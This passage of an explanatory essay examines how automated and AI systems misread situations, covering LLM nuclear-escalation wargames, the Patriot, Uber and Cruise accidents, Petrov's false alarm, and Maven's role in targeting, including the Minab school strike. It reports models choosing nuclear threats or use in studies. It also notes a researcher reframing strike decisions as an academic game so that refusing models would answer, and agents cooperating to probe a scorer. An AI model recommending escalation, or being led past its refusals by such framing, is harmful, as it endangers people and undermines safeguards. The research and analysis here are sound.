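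The largest of these tests, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), is a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI. It posed 76 escalation scenarios as multiple-choice questions, with real countries in the roles, rather than repeating Payne's game. Eight models answered every version five times, with the options in random order. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8 percent (ERNIE) and 23 percent (GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and even Gemini, which chose nuclear use most often, did so in only 1.9 percent of its answers.

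These figures are closer to Payne's than they look, because he counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about sixteen turns on average, or about 32 choices between the two sides. If each choice carried an independent 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, 46 percent of games would include it. That is half of Payne's figure, and his scoring rules and the pressure of a running conflict probably account for much of the remaining difference.

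### How people compare, and whether the games matter

None of these four studies had human players, but Rivera and colleagues point to earlier wargames in which people tended to be more cautious. The closest comparison is a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, who put national-security experts and language models through the same US–China crisis. Touchent quotes them as saying that the models' responses "can be more aggressive". Payne omits the "can" and writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the people, which suggests that human summaries lose caveats too. According to Jensen and colleagues, the Lamparth wargame had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether the experts would have used nuclear weapons less often than the models.

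The researchers largely accept that such games do not predict what a model would do in a real headquarters. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) states that it does not aim to show that models behave as states or leaders do, and Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. Touchent's method gives another reason for doubt. Several models refuse to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so he presented the decision as a move in an academic game. His launch rates therefore include decisions by models that would have refused to answer the direct question.

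Rivera and colleagues reply that military users will also give models goals and background, as the experiments did. They add that leaving the final decision to people may not change much if they come to carry out a model's proposals with little thought. These points make the games relevant to real use, but rates from the games, such as Payne's 95 percent, can't be used to estimate how often a model advising a government would recommend nuclear use.

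The dependence on prompts is a stronger objection to the rates, and also the most useful result of the experiments. Touchent's figures for one model in one position run from 0 to 93 percent, depending on the language of the prompt and a sentence in it about how to reason. In the benchmark, all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That might be a sensible response to the country's situation or a stereotype from the training data, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two.

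These comparisons hold the scenario fixed and change one thing, so they are better evidence than the rates. An officer who asks once sees one recommendation and cannot know that a second request might have produced a different one. Asking several times, as Jensen and colleagues recommend for testing, would reveal the disagreement but not which answer was best. People also disagree, as Kent's board did over Yugoslavia, but the board's members could ask each other what they had meant.

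### Early warning and nuclear decisions

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues point out that language models may still shape the assessments and options that reach those people. A leader with a few minutes to decide will probably read a summary, and the errors described above would then enter the decision even though a person makes it.

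How much a second warning raises the probability of an attack depends on whether it comes from independent data. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and that an early-warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of an attack after an alarm is only about 1 percent. If a second system with the same error rates and its own sensors also raises an alarm, the probability rises to about 91 percent. If the second system only repeats the first one's data, the probability stays at about 1 percent.

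A summary that says "two systems report a launch" could describe two independent warnings or two systems relying on the same data. A report that calls an attack "possible" is also ambiguous. If a single alarm means about a 1 percent chance of attack, a model that reads "possible" as an even chance would overstate the danger about fifty times. A duty officer who doubts an alarm, as one did in the Soviet Union in 1983, needs to know where each warning came from, and a summary can omit this even if every sentence in it is correct.

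## Wrong actions that follow from a wrong reading

A wrong label causes harm only if it leads to a wrong action. If the officer's detector calls a civilian bus a civilian lorry, nobody is worse off, because the rule is to leave both alone. An action is wrong when the rule, applied to the system's label, produces something other than what the operators would have wanted for the object actually on the road. Investigators therefore have to examine the rule as well as the label, and in the best-documented accidents the rule mattered at least as much.

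The table sorts four accidents by how the reading and the response combined.

| Pattern | Case | What was there | What the system registered | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting against the wrong thing | Patriot battery, Kuwait, 2003 | A British aircraft coming home | A missile aimed at the battery | The crew shot it down |
| Failing to act | Uber test car, Tempe, 2018 | A woman pushing a bicycle across the road | A vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, by turns | The car didn't brake in time |
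| A response that suits the label but not the event | Cruise robotaxi, San Francisco, 2023 | A woman under the front of the car | A collision at the side | The car pulled over and dragged her |
| A chain of reactions | Three Mile Island, 1979 | A leaking seal in a nuclear plant | A series of separate faults | Safety devices reacted one after another while the reactor overheated |

An accident can fit more than one row. The Uber car, for example, planned to steer around an object its software treated as stationary, which would have been sensible if it had been.

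### The Tornado over Kuwait

A Patriot battery uses radar and missiles to shoot down aircraft and other missiles. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals, so the battery's crew may fire at them in self-defence. On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

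The Patriot computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply from the *identification friend or foe* (IFF) system, a radio on friendly aircraft that answers a coded signal. The Tornado's flight profile met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile as it began its descent. Its IFF didn't answer, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The Patriot's screen then displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired on it.

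The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. In landmine terminology, the target profile was "descends like this and doesn't reply", and the intended target was "a missile attacking us". A friendly aircraft with a broken radio fits the profile but is not an intended target.

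A friendly aircraft that looks like an incoming missile may be too rare to appear in trials. Suppose one friendly descent in twenty resembles a missile's path, and one friendly aircraft in 500 has a silent IFF transponder. If the two are unrelated, one friendly flight in 10,000 fits the whole profile. An air war with thousands of flights could still include one.

The true rate was probably worse than such a calculation suggests, because the IFF had known reliability problems. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* quotes a US Defense Science Board task force that had seen poor IFF performance "in many training exercises" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq.

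People made the final decision, since the Patriot was in a mode that required human approval for each shot. The inquiry uses "autonomous" to mean that the battery was working without its headquarters. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought that a wider picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

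The crew followed their rules, and US Central Command's report, quoted by FlightGlobal, likewise describes the shot as "perceived self-defence". Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it had focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. Reacting quickly is good advice against a real anti-radiation missile, but the inquiry found that if the crew had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew took an irreversible action based on a label that might have lasted only a short time.

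Engineers had programmed these criteria into the computer, so the case isn't direct evidence about machine learning. It does show that a written rule can have an interpretation gap as wide as any learned category's, even when people can read the rule and could have tightened it. The case doesn't show whether a classifier trained on radar tracks of friendly aircraft would have recognised the Tornado's descent or learned to rely on the IFF reply as a shortcut.

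### Changing labels in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official US accident report, reconstructs what the software recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
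|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

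The sensors had detected her in plenty of time, and the car should have avoided her under any of these labels if the software had predicted where she was going. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, which would have shown it moving steadily across the road. The software then based its prediction on a typical goal for the new label. A vehicle or bicycle normally follows its lane, and "other" objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

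The interpretation gap here was within a single system. The part that assigned labels used "other" to mean "unknown", but the part that predicted movement took it to mean "not moving". The label "bicycle" was partly right, since there was a bicycle, but it implied that someone was riding it along the road. The software also had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk and never labelled the woman a pedestrian.

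The delay used up the distance the car needed to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. At about 20 metres per second (45 mph), the car would have travelled 26 metres in the 1.4 seconds it needed to reach full braking, then another 16 metres before stopping. It therefore had to start braking 42 metres away, or just over two seconds before impact at its original speed. Half a second before that deadline, the software labelled the pedestrian a bicycle but predicted that she would stay in the next lane. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop within its braking limits.

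Even then the car didn't brake hard. In an emergency the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator in the driver's seat to take over. Uber had added this pause because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. After the pause, the car would brake up to its limit only if it could still avoid a crash. Otherwise it would just sound an alert and slow down gradually, because the design ruled out hard braking merely to soften an impact. The NTSB found that the main cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She had been looking down towards her phone, and the car hadn't alerted her when the pause began.

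Engineers had chosen the rules that turned unstable labels into a fatal delay, whether or not Uber's classifier learned from examples. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when a crash is unavoidable. Both changes affect how the software responds to a label. A steadier classifier would also have helped, because the software would then have kept the history it needed. The case therefore gives some reason to worry about learned labels that change from one frame to the next, but much more reason to examine how the rest of the system responds when they do.

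### A safe manoeuvre after the wrong collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan struck a woman crossing against the signal and threw her in front of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull out of traffic, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

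According to the engineering firm Exponent, whose technical analysis Cruise (2024) published with its investigation of the accident, the taxi's collision software relied on where its sensors had last placed the object before impact. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that the relevant sensors could detect only one raised leg. The leg was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but the rule for this side impact was a milder response, stopping in the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, the software didn't accept the spot as a place to stop.

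By this point the software had lost track of the woman as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this made no difference to the response, because the collision rules treated everything that wasn't a vehicle or other large object as a person. That cautious default worked, but the designers had not set a similar one for the object's location.

Pulling over would have been reasonable after a light knock on the side, since a car stopped in traffic is a hazard. But according to the recall notice published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, a Cruise car that hit a pedestrian low on the ground in its path might pull over when it should remain stopped.

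The earlier rule for acting suggests that the car should not have moved. If dragging a person is ten thousand times as bad as blocking a lane for a while, the car should move only when the chance that someone is underneath is below about one in ten thousand. The software had far too little information about the collision to be that sure. Checking would also have taken little time, since remote staff had a connection to the car within five seconds, while it was already pulling over.

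Another misreading stopped the taxi. Her body resisted the movement, and the left rear wheel turned out of step with the others. The software registered this as a loss of driving capability and stopped the car. It had not recognized that a person was there, but its response to a malfunction happened to suit the real event. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that the dragging might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

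Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided the impact. Koopman emphasizes another of Exponent's findings, that the taxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had begun to brake as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. It sent the brake command about half a second after she landed. Companies advertise driverless cars as having faster reactions than people, so Koopman has a point in not using the human driver as the only standard. Exponent and Koopman agree about the dragging. Exponent says that an alert driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

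The evidence about machine learning is mixed here, but the learned part supplied useful information that the surrounding software did not use. A deep neural network predicted how people and vehicles would move. It predicted correctly that the woman would be clear of the taxi's lane by the time the taxi arrived, and the taxi sped up towards the crosswalk while she was still in its lane. Koopman thinks this broke a California rule that requires drivers to slow down near a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Later the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan became consistent with a collision, but the planning software checked only whether either path crossed the taxi's own. Cruise blacked out much of the description of the collision response. What remains shows a threshold for detecting contact, four possible sides, a ranking by severity and prescribed stopping manoeuvres, which reads like a set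 of written rules.

### When one system's reaction is another system's input

The Tornado case already involved a small chain of failures. A power failure silenced the aircraft's identification radio (IFF), and a computer on the ground treated the silence as a sign of a missile. Neither machine could report that the radio had failed. Procedures existed for aircraft with a failed IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew about the failure.

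The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, followed a much longer chain of events, and *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* uses it as its model for such accidents. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Automatic devices then stopped the turbines and started emergency pumps, but someone had left a valve closed, so no water flowed. The reactor heated up, and another device shut down the nuclear reaction. Pressure kept rising, and a relief valve opened automatically, then stuck open. A third of the water escaped, which set off another emergency system. All this took thirteen seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the stuck one, partly because a repair tag hid one indicator light and another light had failed.

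Each device reacted to a temperature, pressure or fault signal that earlier events and devices had helped produce. The case shows how such chains work, but not how often they will form among autonomous vehicles or weapons, because all the devices belonged to one plant and none had been trained on examples.

In a closer example, two companies anticipated a conflict between automated systems in a car. The Volvo that Uber converted had its own automatic emergency braking. Uber and Volvo considered it incompatible with Uber's software because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no rule for which system's commands took priority. Uber's system therefore switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever it was driving the car.

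Volvo later simulated the Tempe crash with its own system switched on. In 17 of 20 variations in how the woman moved, the car avoided her, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo was assessing its own product, so the real benefit might have been smaller. The companies had turned the system off to prevent a harmful interaction with Uber's self-driving system, but the NTSB found that doing so without fully replacing it had removed a layer of safety. Uber made it available again after the crash.

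Nobody is in a position to remove a system that belongs to an enemy. Suppose the officer's drone moves closer whenever it detects a radar, and enemy software increases its radar's power whenever a drone comes closer. Each side's system treats the other's reaction as a sign of threat. If the enemy's reaction multiplies the threat level that the drone computes by *a*, and the drone's reaction multiplies the enemy system's by *b*, then after *n* rounds the level has changed by a factor of

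(*ab*)ⁿ.

With *a* = 1.3 and *b* = 0.7, the product is 0.91, and after ten rounds the level falls to about 39 percent of its starting value. With *b* = 0.9, the product is 1.17, and the level almost quintuples in ten rounds. The drone's makers can't tell whether the level will rise or fall by testing the drone alone, because that depends on the product of *a* and *b*. If a round takes one second, people have ten seconds to notice the rise before it reaches that size.

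The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how large such an interaction can become among learned systems, because hundreds of agents read one another's posts on the shared message board. But the agents seem to have been cooperating to understand the scorer, so the attack is only weak evidence that they misread one another.

Systems that run the same software can also fail together without reacting to each other. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* argues that this is a key difference from people, because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make precisely the same mistake. Any Cruise car with the same collision software could have pulled over with a person underneath. But armies also train soldiers to behave alike, and another Patriot crew with the same training and the same symbol on its screen might well have fired too. Shared software also means that one correction can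 repair a whole fleet.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and then four more. According to a Chatham House case study, the alarm came at one of the low points of US–Soviet relations in the Cold War. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the control centre south-west of Moscow, correctly judged it to be false. According to press reports collected by the National Security Archive, an investigation later found that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as a launch.

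Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives Stanislav Petrov's reasons for judging the missile warning false. His main reason was that the United States would have opened a nuclear war with a barrage, not with five missiles. He also doubted the satellite technology. The ground radar, which was more reliable, showed nothing unusual, although it would only have detected real missiles some minutes later.

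A rough calculation illustrates the first reason. In the earlier example, a single alarm implies about a 1 percent chance of attack, or odds of 1 to 99. Suppose one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. The odds of attack then fall by a factor of fifty, to about 1 to 5,000. If the radar still shows nothing once missiles should be in view, the odds fall much further, provided that the radar doesn't depend on the satellites.

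Petrov considered what an attack of this size would be for, a factor the computer evidently did not use. He also compared the alarm with a separate source and with his knowledge of the equipment. Engineers could have written a rule that treats an attack by five missiles as doubtful, but someone would have had to think of it first, and the rule would have been wrong if the United States had ever fired only a few.

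Petrov's case can't prove that people are generally better judges of alarms than machines. The Patriot crew could have ignored the system's wrong label but didn't. They had a minute to decide, had poor contact with other units and had been trained to trust the system, while Petrov had a few minutes, another sensor to wait for and a low opinion of the satellites. One good decision doesn't show how often other officers would have made it. Petrov's reasons come from what he said afterwards, and Physics Today calls his judgement a hunch. We also don't know what his superiors and the Soviet leadership would have done if he had reported an attack, and they might have doubted it too.

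The press reports say that the military first praised him, then interrogated him repeatedly and finally reprimanded him for errors in his logbook. An officer who heard about this might be more reluctant to doubt an alarm.

The alarm resembles a distributional shift, since the satellites encountered a combination of sunlight and cloud that their designers had not allowed for. It is not evidence about machine learning, however, because the public explanation does not involve training examples.

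### Why the reactions surprised their designers

The behavior of all four systems whose software or sensors have been described in detail can be explained. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the Cruise accident, and the Uber system reported no failures on the trip. The Patriot applied the criteria in its computer, and the Soviet satellites responded to a real flash of infrared light. Software that checks for malfunctions finds nothing in such cases, because every part is working as designed.

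One reason for the surprise is that designers write the response to a label with its usual cause in mind. An object that doesn't answer an IFF signal is usually not a friend, an object that a driving system can't identify often isn't about to move, and a side impact is usually a scrape. The response works in these cases, and designers may stop noticing that the label covers others.

Precautions also caused much of the harm. Uber's one-second pause was meant to prevent dangerous swerves, and Cruise's pullover was meant to get a damaged car out of traffic. The Patriot crew fired early because waiting can be fatal when the missile is real. The Soviet satellites viewed the missile fields at a grazing angle, which normally kept reflected sunlight out of the picture, but near the equinox that angle probably let clouds reflect sunlight into the sensors. Designers tend to check whether a precaution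 prevents the danger it is meant for, and each of these might have passed.

Long experience without accidents can reassure people more than it should. Cruise had driven more than five million miles before its first pedestrian injury. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and the company's records list no earlier crash in which one struck a pedestrian. If the trips are alike and independent, 50,000 of them without such a crash rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only rates above about one in 17,000 trips. The trips are even weaker evidence about the risk to people who cross in the dark with a bicycle, since the cars would have met few of them.

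*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* draws a more general conclusion from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of *normal accidents*. Complex systems have too many possible interactions for anyone to list, and when their parts are *tightly coupled*, so that one failure quickly causes the next, people have no time to intervene. Accidents then become inevitable over a long enough period, even if each is unlikely. The theory fits Three Mile Island well, but it fits the road accidents less well because those systems failed to account for ordinary possibilities, such as people crossing roads away from crossings or a collision leaving a person under a car.

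Koopman reports that Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to track a pedestrian through such an impact, and also used the phrase "insane hypothetical". That is fair if designers need only prepare for another car throwing a pedestrian under the taxi. But Koopman points out that if the woman had seen the Nissan coming, she might have run back to the pavement across the taxi's path. The taxi would then have needed the same ability to anticipate, in a situation any city driver has seen. The accident looks more surprising the more narrowly one describes it, and a designer who plans only for the narrow description will leave out the common cases along with the rare one.

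## What operators take the machine's output to mean

An operator can draw a wrong conclusion from a correct label. When a screen shows "vehicle", an officer may infer that the vehicle is dangerous. That inference may be sound, because the officer knows things the camera can't show, but nothing on the screen separates it from what the system computed.

People can make a similar mistake with target lists. A building is on a list because somebody put it there on some date, but a planner in a hurry may assume that somebody has looked at the building recently.

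### The vehicle near Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Three farm workers were driving home from an olive press about 300 metres away. Most American surveillance was trained on the compound, but *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that software from Project Maven detected their vehicle, which the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two of the men, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm.

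Shabibi's account of Maven's role in this comes from Katrina Manson's history of the project. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that he was a civilian casualty. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

If this account is right, the detector correctly detected a vehicle, but that did not show whether the vehicle was a threat. By Bayes' theorem, if the software marks hostile and civilian vehicles at the same rate, a mark does not change the odds that a vehicle is a threat. Any reason for suspicion had to come from other evidence, such as the vehicle moving at night close to a raid.

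The mark could still have been decisive, since nobody can attack a vehicle they haven't noticed. The commander may have taken a detection by military software as a sign of hostility, or he may have been ready to attack any vehicle that close. It's unclear which, because the published accounts don't include what he saw or what his staff told him.

### Maven and Claude

Maven began as a set of detection programs and grew into the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the detection part uses AI to make a first pass through imagery that analysts could never get through themselves, and flags objects for them to examine. The rest of the system combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff assemble target lists and plan strikes. A planner may therefore see an object that a network detected that morning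 in the same interface as a building that someone entered by hand years ago.

Accounts of what Anthropic's Claude does inside Maven differ a good deal. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that it scans and summarises documents. Military Times describes a larger role, in which it ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran in 2026. Even summarising matters, because a summary that leaves out the date of a satellite image could mislead a planner as badly as a poor ranking.

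Palantir played a part in that war. Its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said people would look back on the war as the first large combat operation that AI really drove, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026).

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. Other counts go as high as the Iranian Red Crescent's 175.

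The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It had been walled off since 2015, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and satellite images from 2018 show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. TimesLIVE's *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years long online presence* (2026) describes how Reuters found the school's website, which had photographs of the girls in class, and a local business listing that included the school. But the American record still listed the building as a military site. Bloomberg's sources say it was recorded as a Revolutionary Guard facility, while Newser relays a claim that the military had categorised it as a factory, possibly by confusing it with a nearby arms depot.

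An American analyst had noticed the change and in 2019 wrote a remark about it in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official database that the US military uses to develop targets. *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an earlier Bloomberg report that the Los Angeles Times ran in June, adds that people reviewed the same building several more times in the following years and never updated the database. The New York Times had reported that the analyst told one other person, and that targeting staff were using seven-year-old imagery.

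The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people typing in entries. Its replacement is years behind schedule. Outdated entries are common enough that in 2017, when war with North Korea seemed possible, intelligence staff needed more than a year to update several thousand targets there.

Even slow change adds up over such periods. If one listed building in a hundred passed into civilian use each year, an entry left unchecked for seven years would have a 0.99⁷, or about 93 percent, chance of still being right. On a list of 1,000 such buildings, about 68 would be wrong. Nobody has published the real rate for Iran, and most sites on the list probably had newer information, but a planner who reads "on the list" as "checked" in effect assumes that the rate is zero.

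The war plan left little time to find out. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming attack shortened the final work on targets, and that Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to several minutes. The Pentagon had also reduced the civilian-harm team at Central Command (Centcom), which ran the operation, from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the school. Such reviews had become routine but weren't mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have identified a problem.

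### Rival accounts of the strike

In the first weeks, many people suspected that an AI had chosen the school. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the analysts who compile target lists years ahead of a war. They said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the compound was a fixed site on a long-standing list. Albergotti adds that AI probably wouldn't have made this mistake, since a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That may be true of software built to compare old and new images of every target, but it is little evidence of how the software planners had in February would have performed.

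In Bloomberg's September account, officials who had worked on the Pentagon's inquiry described an accumulation of small failures, including that some Centcom staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven. Some of these staff expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The officials couldn't explain where that expectation came from.

Palantir denies any fault, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people who know its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that military users often come to understand a tool differently from how the contract describes it.

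These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Albergotti's sources explain how the record became wrong, and Bloomberg's explain why nobody caught the error. Palantir's denial concerns what the company had agreed to provide, and staff can rely on a check even if no contract requires it. After the strike, Palantir built a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter. This suggests that Maven had no such check in February, or a much weaker one.

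People had classified the site of the strike, apparently correctly at first, but the record went out of date. The interpretation gap lay in what other people took that record, and the software that displayed it, to mean. No published account describes a trained network labelling a picture of the school as a naval base. The New Indian Express likewise notes that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI decided to attack the school, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that Claude apparently played no decisive role in selecting it.

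Most of this comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has not released its inquiry. The investigators submitted it in April. In October, Bloomberg's sources said that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the Pentagon to give it to lawmakers. CNN has also reported that the Pentagon delayed a separate intelligence review (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*).

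The public doesn't know what Maven displayed about the site, whether the entry carried a date, or whether Centcom started *target vetting*, an optional extra review of the intelligence behind a target. These details would help show how operators interpreted the output. Centcom vetted some targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this formal process. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable".

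### When no alert appears

An operator who expects a system to catch a certain kind of error will read its silence as good news. How good the news is depends on how often the system would have caught the error. Let *s* be the share of entries that are out of date and *d* the chance that the software flags such an entry. If it never flags a correct entry, the chance that an unflagged entry is out of date is

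*s*(1 − *d*) / (*s*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *s*).

Given the 6.8 percent risk from the invented list, someone who believes that the software catches nine in ten stale entries will put the risk for an unflagged building at about 0.7 percent. If the software doesn't check for staleness at all, *d* is zero and the risk is still 6.8 percent, almost ten times as high. The screen looks the same in both cases, showing an entry with no warning beside it.

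The staff who trusted Maven in this way had some reason to, because a system that draws on more than 150 sources looks as if it compares them, and some software does. For the same reason, a target that nobody had looked at properly since 2019 might have seemed as solid as one that an analyst had researched the previous week.

### Strikes in Somalia

The cases of one school and one car cannot show whether Maven makes civilian deaths more or less likely overall. Shabibi examined this question for Somalia in an analysis for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, published jointly with The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). Manson reports that Maven reached a US special forces base at Baledogle in December 2017, and that its models had first been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Shabibi found that civilian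 harm rose with the introduction of Maven, and found no evidence that the software reduced harm or made strikes more accurate.

The argument rests on timing. The military keeps secret how many strikes Maven's software assisted, so outsiders can't compare strikes that used it with strikes that didn't. They can only compare the periods before and after it arrived, and other things changed between them. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump relaxed the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. US Africa Command counted 35 strikes in Somalia in 2017 and 63 in 2019. With that increase, total harm would rise even if the average harm per strike fell by 40 percent.

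Another study using Airwars data, by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, reviewed 884 American and coalition air operations in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia. It linked the civilian toll mainly to the authorisation rules and the amount of civilian harm that commanders could accept. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* gives its lowest documented total for Somalia between 2007 and May 2025 as 216 civilians killed or wounded. With so few casualties over eighteen years, a few bad strikes can make the count jump from one period to the next.

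Maven's contribution to strikes in its first months is also uncertain, because special operators in Somalia initially thought it useless and disconnected it. Grave errors happened without Maven too. In September 2016, more than a year before it arrived, a US strike in Somalia killed up to 22 members of friendly forces.

So the analysis can't show that Maven caused more deaths. It does count against the claim, often made by advocates of military AI, that such software spares civilians by making strikes more precise. If Maven had greatly improved targeting, one might expect some sign of it in the record, although the looser rules could easily have hidden a modest improvement.

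### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Psychologists divide the resulting errors into errors of *commission*, in which someone acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of *omission*, in which someone misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Expecting Maven to flag old data would lead to errors of omission.

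Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested students on a simulated flight task. All of them had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it missed the event about 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for those without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the instruments in front of them contradicted it.

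Experts also follow wrong suggestions from machines. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast X-rays with ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell less, from 82 to 46 percent.

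Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to a strike decision in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Volunteers briefly saw images that marked people as enemies or civilians, then had to classify one from memory and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50. The volunteers couldn't look at the image again, so if they were unsure of their memory and believed the robot was competent, it was sensible to change their minds, and their mistake was believing that the robot was competent.

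What people believe about a machine's output varies with what they know about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore make an operator worse at judging how much to rely on AI.

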